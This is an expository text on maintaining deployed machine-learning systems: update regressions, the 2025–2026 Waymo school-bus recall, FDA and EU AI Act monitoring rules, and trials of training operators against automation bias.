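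Restricting use is often the fastest step because it doesn't require changing the model's weights. Waymo, the self-driving car company, did this twice in 2026. It tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix, because its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

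When a system is restricted to a narrower set of operating conditions, a proof that covered every input in the original set still holds, but failure-free hours count as evidence only if they come from conditions that the system will still meet. Suppose a system has run for 10 million hours without a failure, 3 million of them in conditions that are now excluded. Only 7 million hours still count, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 to about 4.3 per 10 million hours. The restriction also works only if something reliably detects when the excluded conditions begin.

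Changing the threshold suits a system whose scores have shifted but still rank cases well. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI model hadn't changed. Restoring acceptable performance required new thresholds for the updated software.

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Suppose five scans in every thousand show cancer, and a new threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% but also raises the share of healthy patients flagged from 5% to 12%. The share of flagged patients who have cancer then falls from about 7% to under 4%, so an alert gives the radiologist weaker evidence of cancer than before. Proofs about the network's raw scores still hold, but engineers have to redo any proof about the final classification. The hospital can recalculate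 sensitivity and the false alarm rate from stored scores if it knows which of those scans show cancer.

Retraining is the main remedy when the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed, but it invalidates the most evidence. A proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones, although a verifier can recheck the standard collision avoidance properties of a small network in minutes. Engineers can't rerun years of service, so the count of failure-free hours returns to zero unless a further argument links the two versions. That argument has to be strong, because even slight doubt about the new version added millions of test miles in the calculation by Zhao and colleagues. Engineers can't remove the doubt by inspecting the differences between the two sets of weights. A run-time monitor with a verified backup avoids much of the problem, because its proof doesn't depend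 on the network.

Withdrawing a faulty system also removes its benefits. Suppose a scan-reading system finds ten cancers a month that radiologists would have missed, but a new fault makes the radiologists miss two that they would otherwise have found. Switching it off would mean eight more missed cancers a month. Going back to the previous version can be a better choice. The evidence for that version is still valid if conditions haven't changed since, though the hospital loses whatever else the update improved.

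### How a more accurate version can do more harm

Suppose a manufacturer compares two versions of a scan reader on the same 10,000 cases. The old version gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,600.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 300 old errors and makes 200 new ones, which engineers call regressions. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, just as it would if the new version had corrected 100 errors and made no new ones. Measuring accuracy on a larger test wouldn't reveal the regressions, because the average improvement is real. The gain of 100 cases is already about 4.5 times the standard error, so a statistical test would strongly favour the new version.

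The regressions may also be concentrated in one group of patients. For example, one make of scanner might have supplied 1,000 of the images, and the old version might have been right on 950 of them. If all 200 regressions were among those 950, accuracy on that scanner's images would fall from 95% to at most 80%.

Regressions are especially harmful when operators have learned where the old version makes mistakes. Suppose all 500 of the old version's errors were on scans of dense breast tissue. Radiologists check those scans carefully and catch 80% of the network's errors there, so they miss 100. They trust the network on other scans and would catch only 10% of its errors. If the 200 regressions are all on other scans, radiologists miss 180 of them, plus 40 of the 200 old errors that remain. The update reduces the network's errors from 500 to 400 but increases the number that affect patients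 from 100 to 220.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, that is 9,300 out of 9,500, or 97.9%. In experiments with online participants doing a simple simulated task, an update that made the system more accurate could make the person and system perform worse together. They also found that ordinary retraining produced incompatible updates on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk.

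Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training:

$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{all}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{old right}}.$$

The first term measures the new version's errors on all cases, and the second counts its errors again on cases the old version got right. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer regressions but usually less improvement elsewhere. Yan and colleagues later applied a similar idea to image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). Giving extra weight to images the old model classified correctly reduced regressions, and using a group of networks as the old model reduced them further.

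A manufacturer can also set a separate limit on regressions before it releases an update, with a stricter limit for the most dangerous errors. But these limits only catch regressions in situations the test cases cover.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, including Austin, Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, a software update made Waymo's cars worse at staying stopped.

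Waymo explained the fault in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the change.

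On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event that the company later linked to the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district had its own evidence from cameras on its buses.

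Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Every car had the fix eight weeks after the first known event.

The school district, Austin ISD, was not satisfied, and in a letter to Waymo that November it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one case a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five violations suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early. They are weak evidence against the fix itself, because the district's videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple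 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not have the fix until the 17th.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed the company to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December but declined to suspend service because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage because all had received the fix three weeks before Waymo filed the report.

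### After the fix

The district recorded three more violations in December and another on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

These numbers are too small to show whether the fix helped. If schools were open for about five and a half of the eight weeks after 17 November, the earlier rate would have produced about eight violations. The district added five to its count. With an unchanged rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The fix may have reduced violations substantially or hardly at all, but it did not stop them.

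One reason may be that the violations had more than one cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it fixed, so its explanation doesn't cover at least seven of the district's first 19 violations.

The violation on 12 January happened differently, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then sent a a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Preventing a repeat might require better video for the assistant, better training, or a rule that keeps the car stopped until it detects that the signals are off. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, had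 not yet determined the cause when it published this account in March.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so driverless cars are not the only ones that do this. However, the district's police pointed out that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes an assistant chief as saying, "The Waymos were not learning". The comparison is partly unfair because a fleet meets far more school buses than a single driver does. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure. But the complaint is also partly reasonable, because a ticket may change one driver's habits, while a fault in shared software stays in every car until the company corrects it.

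Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the buses' signals. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

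The fix may still have made a difference. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas the period afterwards covered most of a school year, so most incidents could have fallen in the later period even if the rate dropped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging but incomplete evidence, since schools close for the summer and some violations, such as the one Waymo's monitoring recorded on 22 September, don't lead to a citation. The inquiry was still at an early stage in November and could lead to a new or wider recall.

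### What crash rates can show

When it announced the recall, Waymo said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found a similar difference, with 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. They compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same four areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin). The human rates came from police records and estimates of miles driven, with an allowance for unreported crashes.

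Errors in the human estimates are unlikely to explain all of a difference that large. But the human group includes drunk and reckless drivers, so the study doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance. The study pools many software versions, all older than the August 2025 release.

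Crash data could not have revealed the school bus fault. A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash, so it slightly improves the crash rate. If one such violation in 1,000 injured a child, then at 1.5 violations a week over a 36-week school year, Austin would see an injury about once in 19 years. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or 100 million a year, so one extra injury over two decades would not show up in their crash rate, even though the danger to children would be real.

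The overall record is a good argument against taking every car off the road, since many passengers would then travel with human drivers, but it doesn't adequately answer the district's request that the cars stay away only at certain hours. Deciding on that request required data on how often, per encounter, Waymo's cars and human drivers passed stopped buses. Waymo's safety board reviewed information about human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figures.

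### Approving changes in advance

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes when it finds a defect. Waymo therefore needed no approval for either the August release or the November fix. By contrast, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

That requirement can delay a needed correction, so Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve some changes ahead of time. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if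 it follows the protocol. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the plans also cover how to reverse an update that worsens performance.

For example, the maker of scan-reading software might expect hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could allow retraining on images from that scanner if the new version finds at least 90% of cancers overall and at least 85% on every scanner in use. The plan could also require that, among 1,000 cancers in a test set kept out of training, the new version misses no more than five that the old one found. Without the last two conditions, a version that did better on average could pass while failing badly on one scanner, or while making many new errors on cases where radiologists trust it.

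A plan helps only with changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and how much it helps depends on how good its tests are. The November fix passed validation before release, according to Waymo's filing, but cars continued to pass buses. Rotalinti and colleagues think that methods for updating models safely, without losing traceability or approval, are immature. They also note that regulators usually rely on manufacturers to monitor devices continuously, and check on them through audits and reporting duties.

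### Monitoring duties in Europe and under UN rules

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from organisations that use the system, such as hospitals.

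An amendment agreed in 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which in practice also postponed the duty in Article 72. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and the Act lets them combine that monitoring with what Article 72 requires. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the rules of their own sectors.

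Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act. Like the FDA's plans, the Act lets a provider describe some changes in advance. If a system continues to learn in service, changes described in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

Many countries outside the United States apply UN vehicle regulations to cars. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents, have a process for correcting the gaps it finds, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The regulation was written for motorway-type roads, where a car should not encounter a stopped school bus. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has also prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems that covers in-service monitoring and reporting.

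The value of these duties depends on which events a manufacturer has to report. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but Waymo's filing listed no collisions from the school bus fault. To detect such a fault early, a regulator would also need reports of dangerous violations that harmed nobody, and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly.

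## What trials of operator training have found

When a wrong output gets past proof and monitoring, the last protection is a person who notices the error, and people often miss it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of one's own checking. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, such as by recalling a healthy patient because the network gave the scan a high score. This is called a commission error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as a visible tumour on a scan with a low score.

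*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times.

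The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and the others to about 84. Students with the aid also underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Operators can therefore fail to catch an aid's mistakes even when they know it makes them. Students who thought that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

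### Four kinds of training

Training might preserve an aid's benefits while reducing these errors. Courses differ in what they try to change.

| Training | What the operator does | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | Attends a lecture or course on how AI systems work and where they tend to fail | Knowledge about AI |
| Bias warning | Learns about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them | Willingness to check advice |
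| Failure practice | Practises with an aid that makes mistakes | Trust in the aid and the habit of checking it |
| Weak-spot training | Practises on cases with feedback about where this particular aid is right and wrong | Ability to tell which advice to doubt |

General instruction is the easiest to provide, because one course can cover many products. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for example, researchers gave second-year medical students a pilot lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends educating users, but points out that a benchmark score such as 85% means little to most of them, so it suggests giving them plain summaries of how a system is likely to behave.

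Training can also make people too suspicious of an aid's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means recognizing which advice is correct and accepting only that advice.

Suppose an aid advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 100 of them. Before training, operators accept 60% of the wrong advice (commission errors) and mistakenly overrule 1% of the right advice, for a total of 60 + 9 = 69 errors. After a stern warning, they accept only 40% of the wrong advice but overrule 5% of the right advice, for a total of 40 + 45 = 85 errors. The warning cuts commission errors by a third but increases total errors, so it would look like a success in a trial that counted only commission errors.

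### Warning people about automation bias

Skitka's report also describes a test of bias warnings, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. The 144 students worked on the same simulated flying tasks, 48 of them alone and the other 96 in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. They told a third group that they had to check and that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and they explained what commission and omission errors are and how to prevent them. Each session included six chances to make each kind of error.

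| Instructions | Average commission errors (of 6) | Share of wrong directives followed |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must check", plus the bias warning | 2.59 | 43% |

The warning reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Skitka reports that the warned group also did significantly better than the group told only that they must check, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. If the 96 crews were divided equally among the three groups, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, based on the spread of scores, compared with 3 for the difference from the ordinary instructions.

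The warning had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the groups. A likely reason is that, unlike a wrong directive, a missing announcement gives the operator no prompt to check. To catch omissions, the operator has to keep scanning every instrument while also doing the tracking task, and knowing about these errors doesn't give them more time to do so.

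Having a second person made no difference to either kind of error. In a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, professional pilots working in pairs also showed automation bias, but that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Telling people that an aid can fail may affect them less than watching it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008). The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

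All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they practised with it, after a warning that it could fail. For half of them it worked on all ten practice faults. For the others it missed two of the ten, and the experimenters told them afterwards which faults they had failed to detect. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled 11 of the 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

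| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while no alarm was showing | 14 | 19 |
| Omission errors at the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at its second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Commission errors at its wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

These percentages come from only about ten people in each group, but the difference at the first miss is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second miss, the difference had disappeared. The warned-only group had learned as much from one real failure as the others had from the training.

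Operators can learn from a real failure only after they find out about it. The students soon saw the spacecraft's readings go out of range, but a radiologist who wrongly agrees with a network's finding that a scan is clear may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever. Practice with failures is therefore most useful where real failures go unnoticed.

Seeing the aid miss faults did not make the students doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that in a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Students who had seen this later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did no extra checking while no alarm was showing. In both experiments, people lowered their trust only in the function that had failed. A hospital that trains radiologists on a network's false alarms should not expect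 them to get better at finding the cancers it misses, so the practice cases need to include both false alarms and missed cancers.

More checking does not always prevent an error. On earlier faults, students who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, then misread or discounted the evidence. Better training in diagnosing faults would help these students more than training in how to use the aid.

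In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. Both kinds of training left many errors, but each reduced one type substantially. A hospital or an airline would value a one-third reduction in commission errors if other errors didn't increase.

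### From scripted aids to learned ones

The aids in these experiments were conventional programs, not learned components, and they failed exactly where the experimenters had planned. Participants could also consult instruments that were always right, or work out the true fault from the readings. A radiologist has no such instrument, because the scan itself is ambiguous and checking the network's answer means making the diagnosis again.

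Learned aids also make it harder to decide what to teach. The maker of a rule-based alarm can list the faults it has no rule for. A network's weaknesses depend on its training data, and engineers have to find them by testing. Retraining the network may change these weaknesses and make earlier lessons for operators misleading.

The errors themselves do carry over. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

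| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, this measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product. The 30% error rate is also high. An aid that was wrong less often would mislead radiologists on fewer cases but also give them less reason to stay alert.

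Radiologists also make omission errors when reading mammograms with AI. A study that recorded their eye movements found that their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They looked at those cases less often and for less time. This fits the account from the older experiments that people's attention follows the aid's alerts.

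Experience seems to protect people only partly. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue that experts are no better protected from complacency than amateurs, because it is partly a carelessness that people learn from working with a reliable system. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors. These can both be true, since years of reading mammograms help a person recognise a wrong answer, even if long use of a reliable aid may weaken the habit of looking for one.

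Saadeh and colleagues also describe a 2023 trial in which clinicians at every level of expertise showed automation bias, even though the AI improved their accuracy overall. Nearly half of the errors they made with AI were associated with its misleading effect, yet in interviews all of them denied being misled. A hospital therefore can't judge a training course by asking participants whether they now rely on the AI appropriately.

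### AI-trained physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

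The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half saw the model's unaltered recommendations. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group graded the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
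|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference is 8.3 to 19.7. Errors in the advice made the doctors' work worse, even though they had been trained and could ignore the model.

The trial does not show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), stated that all the doctors would complete the course before taking part. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would also have had to give the flawed and unaltered advice to doctors who had not taken it. The published result, a 14-point drop among trained doctors, is compatible with the course having helped, made no difference or done harm. The course would have halved the damage if the flawed advice had lowered untrained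 doctors' scores by 28 points, made no difference if it had lowered them by 14, and made things worse if it had lowered them by only 10.

The trial also can't show that the errors came from trusting a machine, because wrong advice from a textbook or a confident colleague might have done as much harm as ChatGPT's. To attribute the errors to automation bias, a trial would need another group that received the same wrong advice under the name of a human specialist. The result is equally worrying for patients whatever the cause, but the cause affects what a course should teach. Warnings about machines may help if doctors trust machines too much, but if they are bad at rejecting any plausible wrong answer, they need practice in testing a diagnosis.

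Another difficulty is that the comparison group received good advice instead of none. A doctor who spotted all three planted errors would still have had to diagnose those cases without the model's help. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, an average loss of 14 points over six cases means an average loss of about 28 points on those three. In an earlier trial with 58 trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources only. Losing good advice could therefore account for much of the loss, even if nobody was misled. The two trials involved different doctors and produced different overall scores, so the close match may be a coincidence. A third group with no AI advice would have separated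 the effect of losing good advice from the effect of being misled.

The earlier trial also found that under-reliance lowered doctors' scores. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so these trained doctors must sometimes have failed to use good advice. The trial's report concludes that the results underline the need for AI education, but the trial, like the later one, included no untrained doctors for comparison.

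In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the screen showed ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, so their training had also left room for improvement.

### Teaching people where an aid is weak

Weak-spot training aims to make people doubt an aid's advice where it is likely to be wrong, instead of doubting all of it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposed an onboarding phase in which new users practise on selected examples before working with an aid. About half of the online participants who received this training correctly worked out where the AI made its errors, and they performed better than the rest. This is limited evidence for the training, because people who are quick to spot a pattern may also be better at the task.

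Half the participants had not found the pattern themselves, so *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a five-step method for finding it and putting it into words for them.

1. Ask people to do the task alone and then with the aid, and record when they use its answer.
2. Work out for each case whether the person or the aid was more accurate.
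3. Search for groups of similar cases in which people's present habits cost them accuracy, because they use the aid where they should ignore it or ignore it where they should use it.
4. Have a language model describe each group in plain words, then refine the description with examples from inside and outside the group.
5. Teach new users these descriptions, each with advice to use or ignore the aid.

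The third step looks for the groups with the largest gain,

$$G = \sum_{i} \left[\,\ell_i(\text{present habit}) - \ell_i(\text{new rule})\,\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if the final answer to case $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a group contains 100 night-time images. The aid is right on 90 of them, people alone are right on 70, and people currently take the aid's answer for a randomly chosen 20. They then get about $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 70 = 74$ right, or 26 wrong. The rule "use the aid at night" would leave only 10 wrong, so the gain is 16.

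Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks, with about 50 online participants in each condition. In one task, people looked at 20 blurred photographs taken from a car and decided whether each contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 79.0% correct | 72.9% correct |
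| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with aid, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with aid, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Aid's answer used, no onboarding | 16.5% of cases | 40.0% of cases |
| Aid's answer used, after onboarding | 25.5% | 40.6% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants who used the aid without onboarding had seen only a summary of its performance, with figures such as 90% accuracy on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. They did no better than people working without the aid. This suggests that general instruction is unlikely to help, since it usually conveys less about a specific product than this summary did.

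The trained participants used the aid more, so at least part of the improvement may have come from accepting good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The trial reported overall accuracy and did not count commission and omission errors separately.

It is also uncertain whether the lessons themselves caused the gain. Another group practised on cases selected by a different method and reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than people without onboarding, so Mozannar and colleagues infer that familiarity with the task can't explain their own result. But the two onboarded groups differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice with feedback might account for most of the gain, whichever cases the trainers choose.

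Onboarding had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants had less to gain from knowing when to ignore the model because it was far better than they were, and that its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already indicated when to be careful. Training on an aid's weak spots should therefore help most when the person and the aid are about equally good but make different mistakes, as may be true of an experienced radiologist and a model that reads scans.

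A hospital that wants to train its radiologists this way needs a labelled set of its own scans, including cancers that the network missed. Rereading random samples, as described earlier for monitoring, would supply some of these. The hospital would also have to revise the lessons after each update to the network.

### What the trials measured, and when

A course can change what people know without changing how they use an aid, or change how they use it without reducing their errors. The table shows which of these outcomes each trial measured and how long after training it measured them.

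| Trial | Training and comparison | Time of test | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Bias warning, against two kinds of ordinary instructions | Same session | Error | A third fewer commission errors than with the mildest instructions; no change in omission errors |
| Manzey, Bahner and Hüper | Practice with wrong diagnoses, against a warning | Test phase after practice | Reliance | More checking of diagnoses; no extra checking between alarms |
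| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed faults, against a warning | Same session | Reliance and error | Fewer omission errors at the first miss; no change in commission errors |
| *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* | Selected practice cases | After the teaching phase | Knowledge and error | Half learned where the AI fails, and they did better |
| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights | Weak-spot training, against a summary of the aid's accuracy | Straight after | Reliance and error | Accuracy up 5.4 points |
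| Mozannar and colleagues, questions | Weak-spot training, against a summary of the aid's accuracy | Straight after | Reliance and error | No change |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour course for everyone | After the course | Error | Planted errors lowered scores; effect of the course unknown |

The trials that compared trained people with others tested them within hours of the training. Operators need the effect to last for months, while they get used to trusting an aid that is nearly always right. The radiologists and radiographers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* read about 6,000 examinations a year on average. If five in every thousand show cancer and the aid misses 10% of those, each reader will see about three of its misses a year and may not find out about any of them at the time. Nothing in the table shows that a warning still affects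 how radiologists read scans months later.

That screening study also illustrates the training a hospital might receive with a product. The vendor provided a ten-minute video and 100 cases, each showing the AI's decision, whether cancer was present and, if so, where. This is much closer to weak-spot training than to a general lecture. But all 22 readers received the training, so the study can't show what effect it had.

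A set of 100 cases can also easily leave out a rare weakness. Suppose 50 of them are cancers, chosen at random, and the network tends to miss a type that makes up one cancer in 100. The chance that the set contains no example of that type is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Trainers can avoid this by including cases that the network got wrong, but they should tell readers that errors are more common in the set than in practice. Otherwise readers may trust the network too little.

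Most of the controlled evidence also comes from students and paid online volunteers rather than the operators who most need training. None of these trials trained drivers of partly automated cars, whose task resembles the monitoring in the spacecraft experiment but gives them much less time to act. A driver may have only a second or two to notice that the car has failed to detect a stopped vehicle.

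### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers training in three places. One is Article 4, which requires providers and deployers, the organisations that supply and use AI systems, to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The measures should take account of people's existing knowledge and training and of the setting in which they will use the system, but no organisation has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended article, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

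According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission proposed replacing the article's duty on organisations with a task for itself and the member states to encourage literacy. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty for providers and deployers, softened to "support". The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

The Act requires more of organisations that supply or use high-risk systems, but these requirements will not apply until the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight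 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendment kept this requirement.

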